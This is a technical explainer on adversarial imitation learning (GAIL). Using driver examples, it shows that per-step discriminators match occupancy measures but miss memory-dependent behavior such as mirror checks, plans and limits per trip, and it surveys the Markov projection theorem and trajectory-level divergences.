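# Per-step discriminators and human demonstrators who act on memory, plans and hidden state

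## What does a per-step discriminator compare?

In imitation learning, engineers record a demonstrator, often a person, and train a program (the learner) to behave as the demonstrator did, instead of writing down a goal. The simplest method, behavior cloning, fits a model that predicts the demonstrator's next action. A small error takes the learner somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its predictions are worse, so errors accumulate. Adversarial imitation learning lets the learner act during training. A second model, the discriminator, learns to classify behavior as the demonstrator's or the learner's, and the learner receives a reward for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

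Ho and Ermon (2016) gave the method its standard form in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, usually shortened to GAIL. Their discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time: the situation at a single step and what the learner or demonstrator did in it. Per-step discriminators remain common. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) calls a classifier on such pairs the most common approach, and Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) use one to train simulated road users in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) applies a closely related discriminator, which scores two consecutive states, to humanoid walking.

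### A driver and her record

Suppose a driver changes lanes only if she checked her mirror a few seconds earlier. Real drivers follow this rule loosely, but the timing is realistic. In *Active training and driving-specific feedback improve older drivers' visual search*, Lavallière, Simoneau and colleagues (2012) cut their on-road video to begin 15 seconds before the car moved sideways, because earlier experiments had found mirror and blind-spot checks that far ahead of the maneuver.

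*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to recordings of real highway traffic in California. The state is a list of 51 numbers, updated ten times a second. Eight describe the car and its place in the lane (speed, length, heading, distance to the markings and so on), forty give the distance and relative speed of whatever lies along 20 beams around the car, and three are flags for a collision, leaving the road or driving in reverse. The action is an acceleration and a turn rate. The list doesn't include where the driver looked, so two moments can match in all 51 numbers and still be followed by different actions because she checked her mirror four seconds before one and not before the other.

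The *state* $s_t$ is what the record contains about the situation at step $t$. This is usually less than the full situation, which is why Konstantinidis and colleagues use the term "observation" instead. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, as in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), so a single state contains everything that came before. The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does at step $t$. The *environment dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state, which we assume depends only on the current state and action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, and the *history* at step $t$ is everything in the trajectory up to and including $s_t$, but not $a_t$.

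A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, define it most generally as any function from the history to a probability distribution over actions. A policy is *Markov*, or memoryless, if its action probabilities depend only on the current state, and history-dependent otherwise. The driver is a non-Markovian demonstrator because her next action depends on something besides the recorded state. With the 51-number record, this other factor is missing from the history too. If the researchers added a gaze tracker and logged each mirror check as an action, the history would contain it, but the current state still would not.

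### Counting visits

What a per-step discriminator compares is a pair of tables of visit counts. Let $\rho_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The *occupancy measure* adds these up over the episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later steps less weight:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \rho_t(s,a)$$

This is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits the pair. The definition works for policies with or without memory. Some papers multiply it by $(1-\gamma)$ to make it a probability distribution, but Ho and Ermon do not.

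A three-step episode shows the arithmetic, under the favorable assumption that the record logs mirror checks as actions. The driver starts in the right lane, with an open gap to her left throughout. In half of her drives, she checks the mirror at the first step, changes lane at the second, and stays in the left lane at the third. In the other half, she does not check the mirror and stays in the right lane for all three steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three steps have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

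| State and action | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane, check mirror | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right lane, keep lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.355 |
| Right lane, change lane | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Left lane, keep lane | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

The last column is her occupancy measure. It sums to 2.71, the sum of the weights, and exactly half of that comes from keeping the right lane.

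### The objective and one round of training

GAIL borrows its game from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where one network generates images and another classifies them as real or generated. Ho and Ermon put the learner's policy $\pi$ in the place of the generator and the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ in the place of the real data. They look for a saddle point, a minimum over $\pi$ and a maximum over the discriminator $D$, of

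$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log D(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log\big(1 - D(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Each expectation is an average over the trajectories of the policy in its subscript. $D$ gives every pair a number between 0 and 1, and in this convention a high number means the pair probably came from the learner. The last term rewards causal entropy, the expected randomness of the policy's actions, with weight $\lambda$. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in every task except Reacher, a simulated arm, and the entropy term plays no part in what follows.

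Goodfellow and colleagues and most later work on driving use the opposite convention to the one here, with $D$ high on the real data. Replacing $D$ by $1-D$ converts one into the other. The reward of Kuefler and colleagues, $-\log(1-D)$ in their notation, therefore equals $-\log D$ here.

Each round of training starts by running the current policy in the environment, usually a simulator, to produce a batch of trajectories. The algorithm splits these trajectories and the demonstrator's into separate state-action pairs, then takes a gradient step on the discriminator's weights that raises $D$ on the learner's pairs and lowers it on the demonstrator's. The updated discriminator defines a cost, $c(s,a) = \log D(s,a)$, which is close to zero for pairs that look like the learner's and strongly negative for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. Minimizing this cost therefore moves the learner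 toward the demonstrator's pairs. The algorithm then updates the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. TRPO evaluates each action by its own cost plus the costs of all the steps that follow, so the learner can accept a higher cost now to reach states with lower costs later.

This worked very well in Ho and Ermon's experiments on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid body with 376 observed quantities and 17 action dimensions, GAIL with 80 demonstrated trajectories reached an average score of about 10,200, against 9,575 for the demonstrator and 1,397 for behavior cloning. It needed 1,500 rounds of practice, each with 50,000 state-action pairs. However, the demonstrators were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained by TRPO on each task's true cost, not people, so the results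 do not show how well GAIL would imitate a demonstrator like the driver.

### The best possible discriminator

Suppose that the policy stands still for a moment and the discriminator trains to its optimum. Because an expected discounted sum over a trajectory is the same thing as a sum over pairs weighted by occupancy, the part of the objective that contains $D$ becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} \Big[ \rho_\pi(s,a) \log D(s,a) + \rho_{E}(s,a) \log(1 - D(s,a)) \Big]$$

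where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. If $D$ can be any function of the pair, its value at one pair places no constraint on its value at another, and the maximization splits into a separate small problem for each pair. Write $a$ for the learner's occupancy there, $b$ for the demonstrator's and $d$ for the score. The derivative of $a \log d + b \log(1-d)$ is $a/d - b/(1-d)$, which is zero at $d = a/(a+b)$, and since the function is concave this is its maximum. So

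$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_{E}(s,a)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues prove the same formula with the labels reversed. On pairs that only the learner visits, the score tends to 1 and the cost tends to zero, its highest value. On pairs that neither the learner nor the demonstrator visits, the score is arbitrary and does not matter.

Take a learner that has not trained yet. In the right lane it picks each of the three actions with probability one third, and once in the left lane it stays there. Its occupancy measure, the optimal score and the resulting cost are these:

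| State and action | Demonstrator | Learner | $D^*$ | Cost $\log D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane, check mirror | 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Right lane, keep lane | 1.355 | 0.653 | 0.33 | −1.12 |
| Right lane, change lane | 0.45 | 0.653 | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| Left lane, keep lane | 0.405 | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.43 |

Staying in the right lane for all three steps has a discounted cost of −3.04, compared with −1.26 for changing lane immediately and staying left. The policy step will therefore make lane keeping more likely, which is the right correction because the untrained learner changes lane too often. But the driver's rule is to check the mirror before changing lane, and no entry in the table depends on that check. Changing lane has a cost of −0.52 whether or not the learner has just checked the mirror.

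### What a score of one half means

The derivation assumes that the discriminator can represent any function of its input, that it reaches its optimum before the policy changes, and that both occupancy measures are known exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues need similar conditions to prove that the game converges. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Ho and Ermon point out that with a finite set of demonstrations, most of the demonstrator's measured occupancy in a large environment is exactly zero, so a perfect match would keep the learner from ever visiting a state-action pair missing from the data. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that a stronger discriminator gives lower rewards, which weakens the simulated driver's incentive to avoid ending the episode in a crash, and they added an adaptive offset to compensate. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace much of GAIL's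 instability in dense traffic to a discriminator that penalizes a car for its neighbors' unrealistic driving. Better training or more data may ease these problems. If the assumptions held, any remaining failure would come from what the discriminator receives as input.

Under those assumptions, training reaches its end point when the learner's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's. $D^*$ is exactly 1/2 at a pair when the learner and the demonstrator visit it equally often, so it is 1/2 at every pair either of them visits if and only if the two measures are equal. Ho and Ermon show that the objective at $D^*$ is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two measures, which is zero only when they are equal. In the three-step example, the objective is −3.55 for the untrained learner, and its minimum is −3.76, which a learner reaches only by matching the driver's last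 column.

The score reflects nothing else about the trajectories, because they enter the objective only through the two tables of counts. Consider a second driver who, in half of her drives, checks the mirror and then stays in the right lane. In the other half, she doesn't check and changes lane at step 1. Her counts in the first table are the same as the first driver's, both in total and at each step, so even a discriminator that was also given the time step would score 1/2 throughout. The second driver never checks the mirror before changing lane, whereas the first always does, but no function of a single state-action pair can tell them apart, however large the network that computes it.

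This does no harm when the demonstrator has no memory. Ho and Ermon define their learner's policies as memoryless, and they cite an earlier theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to only one such policy. Matching a memoryless demonstrator's measure therefore recovers the demonstrator's policy, at least in the states it visits. The driver's policy uses memory, so it is outside this class. A learner can still match her occupancy measure exactly, because Laroche and colleagues prove that, with a discount factor below 1, every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy.

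## Why can a policy without memory match a person who uses memory?

The memoryless policy that matches a demonstrator with memory has a simple formula. Take any policy $\pi$ and let $\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)$ be its total discounted number of visits to state $s$. In each state, choose each action in proportion to how often $\pi$ takes it there:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s)}$$

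In states that $\pi$ never visits, $\bar\pi$ can do anything. The theorem is that $\bar\pi$ has the same occupancy measure as $\pi$ for every state and action. We call $\bar\pi$ the *Markov projection* of $\pi$. As with other projections, projecting a second time changes nothing, since a memoryless policy is its own projection in the states it visits.

Suppose the drives of the previous section go on forever, with the driver keeping whichever lane she is in from the third step on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, her discounted totals are 0.5 for mirror checks, 0.45 for lane changes, 5 for keeping the right lane and 4.05 for keeping the left. The first three add up to 5.95, her discounted visits to the right lane. So at every step in that lane, her projection checks the mirror with probability 0.084, changes lane with probability 0.076 and keeps its lane with probability 0.84. The projection stays in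 the right lane from one step to the next with probability 0.9244, which gives it $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.9244) = 5.95$ discounted visits, the same as hers. Its other totals also match hers, but it is equally likely to change lane whether or not it has checked the mirror.

### Why the counts agree

The proof for finitely many states and a discount factor below 1 needs only a few lines. An agent can reach state $s$ at step $t+1$ only by taking some action in some state at step $t$, so

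$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \rho_t(s',a')$$

This holds for any policy, however long its memory, because the environment dynamics depend only on the current state and action. Once the driver has turned the wheel, the car goes where it goes whether or not she looked first. Multiply both sides by $\gamma^{t+1}$, add over all steps, and include the probability $p_0(s)$ of starting in $s$:

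$$\rho_\pi(s) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \rho_\pi(s',a')$$

This is the *Bellman flow equation*. Its left side counts visits to a state, and its right side counts the ways of getting there.

By the definition of the projection, $\rho_\pi(s',a') = \bar\pi(a' \mid s')\,\rho_\pi(s')$. The state counts of the original policy therefore solve

$$x(s) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \bar\pi(a' \mid s')\, x(s')$$

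The projection is also a policy, so its state counts satisfy the same flow equation. If that equation has only one solution, the two sets of counts must be equal.

Suppose there were two solutions, and let $\delta(s)$ be the difference between them. The starting probabilities cancel, which leaves $\delta(s) = \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \bar\pi(a' \mid s')\, \delta(s')$. Taking absolute values and adding over all states gives $\sum_s |\delta(s)| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} |\delta(s')|$, because the action probabilities and the next-state probabilities each add up to 1. Since $\gamma < 1$, this sum must be zero, so the two solutions have the same state counts. Multiplying those counts by $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ shows that the state-action counts are also the same.

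### A policy that always stops at the third step

Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, continue and stop. The policy continues $n$ times and then stops. It needs memory to count the steps, because the state never changes.

Let $n = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy continues at the first two steps, for a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, and stops at the third, for a total of 0.81. Its projection stops with probability $0.81/2.71 = 0.299$ at every step. The two policies have the same occupancy measure and produce very different episodes:

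| Episode length | Original | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0% | 29.9% |
| 2 steps | 0% | 21.0% |
| 3 steps | 100% | 14.7% |
| 4 steps or more | 0% | 34.5% |

The projection's episodes last 3.35 steps on average, compared with exactly 3 for the original. Only the discounted counts agree. The projection's early stops have a large weight and its late stops a small one, and they total 0.81, as in the original.

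The projection therefore depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same original policy has totals of 1.5 and 0.25, and its projection stops with probability 1/7 and lasts seven steps on average. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the stopping probability approaches 1/3 and the average length approaches 3. The driver's projection also depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it changes lane about once in a hundred steps in the right lane, instead of once in thirteen. The discount factor is a training setting, so choosing it also determines which memoryless driver counts as a perfect imitation of her.

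### Where the theorem comes from

The result predates imitation learning. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) proved that, in a system with finitely many states, for any controller that may use the whole past, some memoryless rule gives every state-action pair the same probability at every step as that controller does. Their memoryless rules, unlike the policies above, may depend on the step number as well as the state. In state $s$ at step $t$, the rule takes each action with the probability that the original controller takes it there, $\rho_t(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho_t(s,a')$. The proof is by induction. If the two controllers give all state-action pairs the same probabilities at one step, they also give all states the same probabilities at the next step, because the same dynamics apply to both. The action probabilities then match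 by the construction of the rule.

This version matters when a discriminator receives the step number along with the state and action, because a learner that also receives the step number can still match perfectly without memory. It also matters when an episode ends after a fixed number of steps. The original three-step drive ends at step 2 whatever the driver is doing, and the flow equation does not account for this. A learner that applies the simple ratio to the totals of that short drive changes lane with probability 0.195 and makes 2.25 discounted visits to the right lane, compared with the driver's 2.305. A learner that uses the step number matches her exactly by checking the mirror with probability 0.5 at the first step, changing lane with probability 0.5 at the second, and keeping its lane at the third.

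Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* made the step-by-step version standard, and papers on different problems rely on it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) uses it to prove that when a person follows only some of an algorithm's recommendations, recommendations based on the whole history do no better than the best memoryless ones. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) extends the theorem to environments where each action takes effect a fixed number of steps after the policy chooses it.

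*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) brought the version with discounted totals into imitation learning. Earlier algorithms for learning from an expert produced "mixed" policies, which randomly pick one of several memoryless policies at the start and follow it to the end. A mixed policy has memory because it must stick to its initial choice. Syed and colleagues averaged the occupancy measures of the component policies and took the ratio, which gave them a single memoryless policy with the same expected reward. They also showed that every non-negative solution of the flow equation is the occupancy measure of a memoryless policy. This let them compute a policy by solving a linear program. On their largest test, a 256 by 256 grid, solving it directly took 589 seconds, compared with 1,470 for the fastest older method.

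Recordings usually come from many people. *A property of sequential control processes* (Strauch and Veinott, 1966) shows that when a rule is picked at random at the start, a single rule can give the same probabilities for the whole process. A dataset from a hundred drivers with different habits therefore has the same statistics as one from a single driver with memory. The theorem then gives a single memoryless policy that matches the whole group's counts. The same holds for one driver who decides before setting off whether she is in a hurry.

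The 51 numbers in the highway recordings vary continuously, so the finite proof does not strictly apply to them. Laroche and colleagues presented the general theorem as their main contribution. A year later, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) acknowledged in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* that textbooks had reported it for decades for countable states and actions, and they claimed only the extension to continuous spaces. Even that extension seems to have been known already for discounted problems. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019) state in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* that policies with full memory and memoryless policies produce the same set of occupancy measures. Borel spaces include continuous ones, and they trace the result to work from 1988, 1997 and 2012.

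### When the match breaks down

Discounting keeps every count finite, because the counts over all pairs always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without it, Laroche and colleagues require the occupancy measure to be *sigma-finite*, which means that one can divide the states and actions into countably many pieces, each with a finite expected number of visits. Suppose there is one state, and a driver checks her mirror once at the start and keeps her lane forever after. Her undiscounted counts are 1 for checking and infinity for keeping the lane. A memoryless policy checks with the same probability at every step, so its expected count of checks is either zero or infinite and cannot match hers. Feinberg and colleagues warn that in general, without discounting, a memoryless policy with the same expected totals may not exist. They name as an exception the models in which every policy reaches a final state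 in finite expected time.

Long-run averages cause a similar problem. The driver in the endless drives spends half of her time in the right lane, averaged over many drives. If a memoryless policy does not use the step number, it may never change lane, in which case it spends all its time in the right lane. Otherwise it changes sooner or later, and in the long run spends almost no time there. This is why Derman and Strauch needed the step number. They wanted to optimize long-run averages, and earlier work had shown that rules based on the state alone could not produce all of them.

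The proof holds if the driver acts on anything in her own head, such as a memory, a habit or a plan, but not if she acts on facts about the road that are missing from the record. This is because the flow equation needs the recorded state and action to determine the probabilities of what happens next. Suppose a fast car is coming up in the left lane half of the time, the sensors miss it, and the driver changes lane only when she has seen that the lane is clear. Her record contains lane changes and no collisions. A learner with the same sensors, with or without memory, will hit the other car in half of its lane changes, so it cannot match her counts of both lane changes and collisions. The discriminator can detect this failure, but when the road is fully recorded, it cannot detect that the learner has lost the driver's mirror-checking rule.

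### How many policies share the person's counts

Ho and Ermon write of a "one-to-one correspondence" between policies and occupancy measures, a result they take from Syed and colleagues. It holds only among memoryless policies, which both papers simply call policies. Once the learner or the demonstrator may have memory, many policies can share one occupancy measure, so matching the measure does not necessarily mean copying the policy.

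The three-step drive shows how many. Let $q$ be the share of drives in which the driver both checks the mirror and changes lane. Half of all drives must contain a check at the first step, and half must contain a lane change at the second, so the other shares follow:

| First step, second step | Share of drives |
|---|---|
| Check mirror, change lane | $q$ |
| Check mirror, keep lane | $0.5 - q$ |
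| Keep lane, change lane | $0.5 - q$ |
| Keep lane, keep lane | $q$ |

Every $q$ between 0 and 0.5 gives the same counts at every step, and a per-step discriminator scores one half on all of them. The driver has $q = 0.5$, the second driver of the previous section has $q = 0$, and the memoryless rule that uses the step number has $q = 0.25$. A learner with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, could settle on any of these values and be equally optimal, although only $q = 0.5$ copies the driver.

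If two policies share an occupancy measure, a learner can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose which one to follow, and the occupancy measure stays the same. Changing the coin's weight gives a range of policies that all match. The number of ways matching policies can differ grows quickly with the length of the episode. With one state, two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible action sequences. A policy with memory can give them any probabilities that add up to 1, so 1,023 numbers are free. A discriminator that sees each action with its step number constrains ten of them. As long as the person takes each action some of the time at every step, the other 1,013 can vary without changing the score.

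So adding memory to the learner doesn't solve the problem by itself. The driver's behavior becomes one of the optima the learner can reach, but the discriminator doesn't reward it more than the others.

### The entropy bonus favors forgetting

The entropy bonus $\lambda H(\pi)$ in the GAIL objective distinguishes between these optima because it is larger for the memoryless policy. Ho and Ermon do not make this argument. The derivation below uses two standard facts about entropy and is not a published result about GAIL.

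For a policy with memory, the natural definition of causal entropy conditions each action on the history $h_t$, because that is the information the policy uses:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Let $d_t(s)$ be the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, let $q_t(\cdot \mid s)$ be its average action probabilities there, over all the histories that lead to $s$ at that step, and write $\mathcal{H}$ for the entropy of a single distribution over actions. Then

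$$H(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_s d_t(s)\, \mathcal{H}\big(q_t(\cdot \mid s)\big) \;\le\; \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, \mathcal{H}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = H(\bar\pi)$$

The left inequality holds because the history contains the current state, and extra information cannot make an action less predictable on average. The right inequality holds because entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. For a fixed state, the weights $\gamma^t d_t(s)/\rho_\pi(s)$ add up to 1 over all steps, and the average of the $q_t(\cdot \mid s)$ under these weights is $\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)$. Both inequalities become equalities only if the policy is already memoryless, with action probabilities that depend only on the current state.

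The projection has the same occupancy measure, so the discriminator's part of the objective does not change, while the entropy rises. Therefore, for any $\lambda$ above zero, no policy whose actions really depend on the past can be optimal, even if the demonstrator is such a policy. In the stopping example, the original policy is deterministic, so its entropy is zero, while its projection's entropy is 1.65 (in natural-log units). In the three-step drive, the driver who always checks first and the driver who never checks first each have an entropy of 0.69, while the memoryless rule with the step number has an entropy of 1.32.

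In practice, the bonus discourages memory only weakly. Ho and Ermon used it only on Reacher, with a weight of $10^{-3}$. With four demonstrated trajectories, it improved performance slightly, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. At that weight, the bonus separates the driver from her memoryless imitation by about 0.0006 in the objective, while the gap between an untrained learner and a perfect match in the same example is about 0.2. Noise in training could easily hide such a small difference. Ho and Ermon's learners also had no memory, so the bonus could not discourage its use.

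With the weight at zero, as in all their other tasks, the objective gives the same value to the driver and to every policy that shares her counts. The policy that a learner with memory ends up with then depends on things outside the objective, such as its initial weights, its network structure and the order of its updates.

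## Which differences in behavior go unpenalized?

Any policy with the same occupancy measure as the driver has the same expected discounted total of every per-step cost, whether or not the policy has memory. Let $c(s,a)$ be any cost that depends on one state and one action, such as the fuel burned in a step or a penalty for being within ten meters of the car ahead. As in the derivation of the best discriminator, its expected discounted total is $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a)$, which depends on the policy only through its counts. A learner that matches the driver's counts therefore burns as much fuel as she does on average, and it also matches her on per-step costs that nobody thought to write down. This is the usual argument for matching counts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to introduce the family of methods that GAIL belongs to. The argument's one condition is that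 the reward depends only on the current state and action.

If the cost at each step lies between 0 and 1, the expected total costs of two policies differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their counts, so policies with similar counts have similar expected totals. For the driver and the untrained learner in the three-step drive, this bound is 0.70, and the maximum possible total is 2.71.

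Matching the driver's visit counts also keeps the learner out of any state-action pair she never enters, because her count there is zero and so the learner's is too. When the match is imperfect, the learner's chance of ever entering a bad set of pairs is at most its expected number of visits to that set, because every episode that enters the set includes at least one visit.

Discounting weakens this bound for late events, since a visit at step $t$ adds only $\gamma^t$ to the count. The chance of entering the bad set by step $t$ is at most the discounted count divided by $\gamma^t$. With ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $\gamma^t$ multiplies the bound by about 2.7 for the first ten seconds and by about 20 for the first thirty.

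### Ten bad moves on one trip in a hundred

The bound can be far above the driver's own rate. Suppose a trip lasts ten steps on an empty, straight road, and the recorded state is the same at every step. The driver holds her phone at all ten steps on 1% of trips and never touches it on the rest. She makes 0.1 bad moves per trip on average, and the probability of a bad move at each step is 0.01.

The only memoryless policy that matches these figures picks up the phone with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps. It therefore makes at least one bad move on $1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$ of trips, while the driver does so on 1%. Giving the discriminator the step number makes no difference, because the probability is the same at every step.

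The per-step probabilities only restrict the chance of at least one bad move on a trip to between the largest of the ten probabilities, here 1%, and their sum, here 10%. The driver's chance is 1% because her bad moves all fall on the same trips. The memoryless learner's chance is close to 10%, and a learner with memory could reach 10% by never making two bad moves on one trip.

How much this matters depends on how the harm arises. If each second with the phone adds the same small risk, the two are equally dangerous. If a single bad move can do the damage, the learner is almost ten times as dangerous. If only long distraction is dangerous, the learner is much safer, since it almost never holds the phone for ten steps in a row. A crash that ends the episode, however, can happen only once, so its probability equals its expected count, and without discounting a perfect match gives the learner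 exactly the driver's crash rate.

### Rules that link one step to another

Suppose the driver on the same road glances at her navigation screen exactly once per trip, at a step she picks at random. The probability that she glances is 0.1 at each step, and the matching memoryless learner also glances with probability 0.1 at each step.

| Glances per trip | Driver | Memoryless learner |
|---|---|---|
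| 0 | 0% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 19.4% |
| 3 or more | 0% | 7.0% |

The demonstrator and the learner both average one glance per trip, but the learner glances at least twice on 26% of trips. The learner therefore keeps to the demonstrator's limit on the average number of glances, but not to a limit on the number in each trip.

The mirror check is a different kind of rule, in which the driver changes lane only if she has checked. In the three-step drive, where she checks half of the time, the memoryless learner that matches her at every step changes lane unchecked in 25% of drives. If she checks and then changes lane in a share $c$ of her drives, the learner changes lane unchecked in a share $c(1-c)$ of its drives, which is a fraction $1-c$ of its lane changes. This fraction is largest when she rarely changes lane. If she changes lane on 5% of her drives, always after checking,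 95% of the learner's lane changes are unchecked.

The learner doesn't necessarily crash more often in the simulator. Collisions are per-step events, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's per-step distribution has the same expected number of them. A perfect match is possible only if the recorded state already determines what happens after a lane change. The missing check becomes dangerous when the learner drives somewhere else, where a motorcycle that the simulator never modeled may be in the blind spot.

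Plans are the most easily lost. Suppose a driver passes ten forks that all look alike in the record, and she always takes the left branch when going to work and the right branch when going home. Half of her trips are to work and half are home. A memoryless learner that matches her step by step tosses a fair coin at each fork, so it takes the same branch at all ten forks on $2 \times 0.5^{10} = 0.2\%$ of trips. On average it switches branch 4.5 times per trip, while she never does. If 90% of her trips were to work, the learner would take the same branch at every fork on 35% of trips, nearly always the one to work.

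Laroche and colleagues prove that any finite stretch of behavior that a policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability under its Markov projection. The learner can therefore still drive to work, but the probability can be very small, as the 0.2% after ten forks shows. The result also doesn't rule out trips that the driver would never make.

### A total reward that is always 1

In these examples, all the randomness comes from the driver or the learner. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which some of it comes from the environment and the person compensates. An episode has three steps. After the first, the environment moves the person to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0. Both lead to the same final state, where one action gives 0 and the other gives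 1. The person takes the action that gives 1 only after the bad state, so the total reward, or return, is always 1. A market trader who opens in the afternoon only after a poor morning behaves like this.

A memoryless learner's action in the final state cannot depend on the path it took there. If it takes the zero-reward action there with probability $\alpha$, its return is 0 with probability $\alpha/2$, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. Matching the person's counts requires $\alpha = 1/2$, which gives the right average return but the wrong spread, with a quarter of episodes returning 0 and a quarter returning 2.

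Lazzati and Metelli measure the difference between two return distributions by the *Wasserstein distance*, the area between their cumulative distribution functions:

$$\mathcal{W}(p,q) = \int |F_p(x) - F_q(x)|\, dx$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance by which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For returns, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Here that area is $\alpha/2$ between returns 0 and 1 and $(1-\alpha)/2$ between 1 and 2. The total is 1/2 whatever $\alpha$ is, so no memoryless policy comes closer than 0.5 to the person. A small Wasserstein distance would also have kept the mean and variance of the return close. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if two distributions of returns between 0 and $H$ are $\mathcal{W}$ apart, their means differ by at most $\mathcal{W}$ and their variances by at most $4H\mathcal{W}$.

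### What per-step counts leave out

All these losses have the same cause, which is easiest to see in the variance. Write the number of glances on a trip as $N = \sum_t X_t$, where $X_t$ is 1 if there is a glance at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(X_t) + \sum_{t \neq u} \mathrm{Cov}(X_t, X_u)$$

The per-step probabilities determine the first sum but not the second, which also depends on how often the action occurs at both of two steps. On the straight road, the memoryless learner's steps are independent, so its covariances are all zero and its variance is 0.9. The driver's covariances are negative, because a glance now rules out a glance later, and they cancel the first sum exactly, so her variance is zero. With the phone, her covariances are positive, and her variance is 0.99 against the learner's 0.099. A memoryless learner is therefore more variable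 than someone who rations an action and less variable than someone whose lapses come in runs.

Like variance, the chance of a very bad episode, whether each episode stays within a limit, the order of two actions and the consistency of a plan all depend on which steps occur together in one trajectory. In general, occupancy matching guarantees only that the average of any quantity summed over steps matches the demonstrator's.

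### The gap between steps and trajectories

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, put this in a general form. They argue that the real goal of imitation is to match the distribution of whole trajectories. Since the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, they settle for matching the average distribution of state-action pairs. They measure both kinds of mismatch with an *f-divergence*. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$,

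$$D_f(p,q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\Big(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big)$$

Different choices of $f$ give the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the one GAIL minimizes.

Their first theorem is that the divergence between the pair distributions is never larger than the divergence between the trajectory distributions. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which holds that discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. To prove it, draw a trajectory $\tau$ from each policy and pick one of its steps at random to get a pair $z$. Let $P$ be the demonstrator's distribution and $Q$ the learner's. The random pick works in the same way for both, so $P(\tau,z)/Q(\tau,z) = P(\tau)/Q(\tau)$, and therefore

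$$\sum_\tau Q(\tau) f\Big(\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\Big) = \sum_z \sum_\tau Q(\tau,z) f\Big(\frac{P(\tau,z)}{Q(\tau,z)}\Big) \ge \sum_z Q(z) f\Big(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\Big)$$

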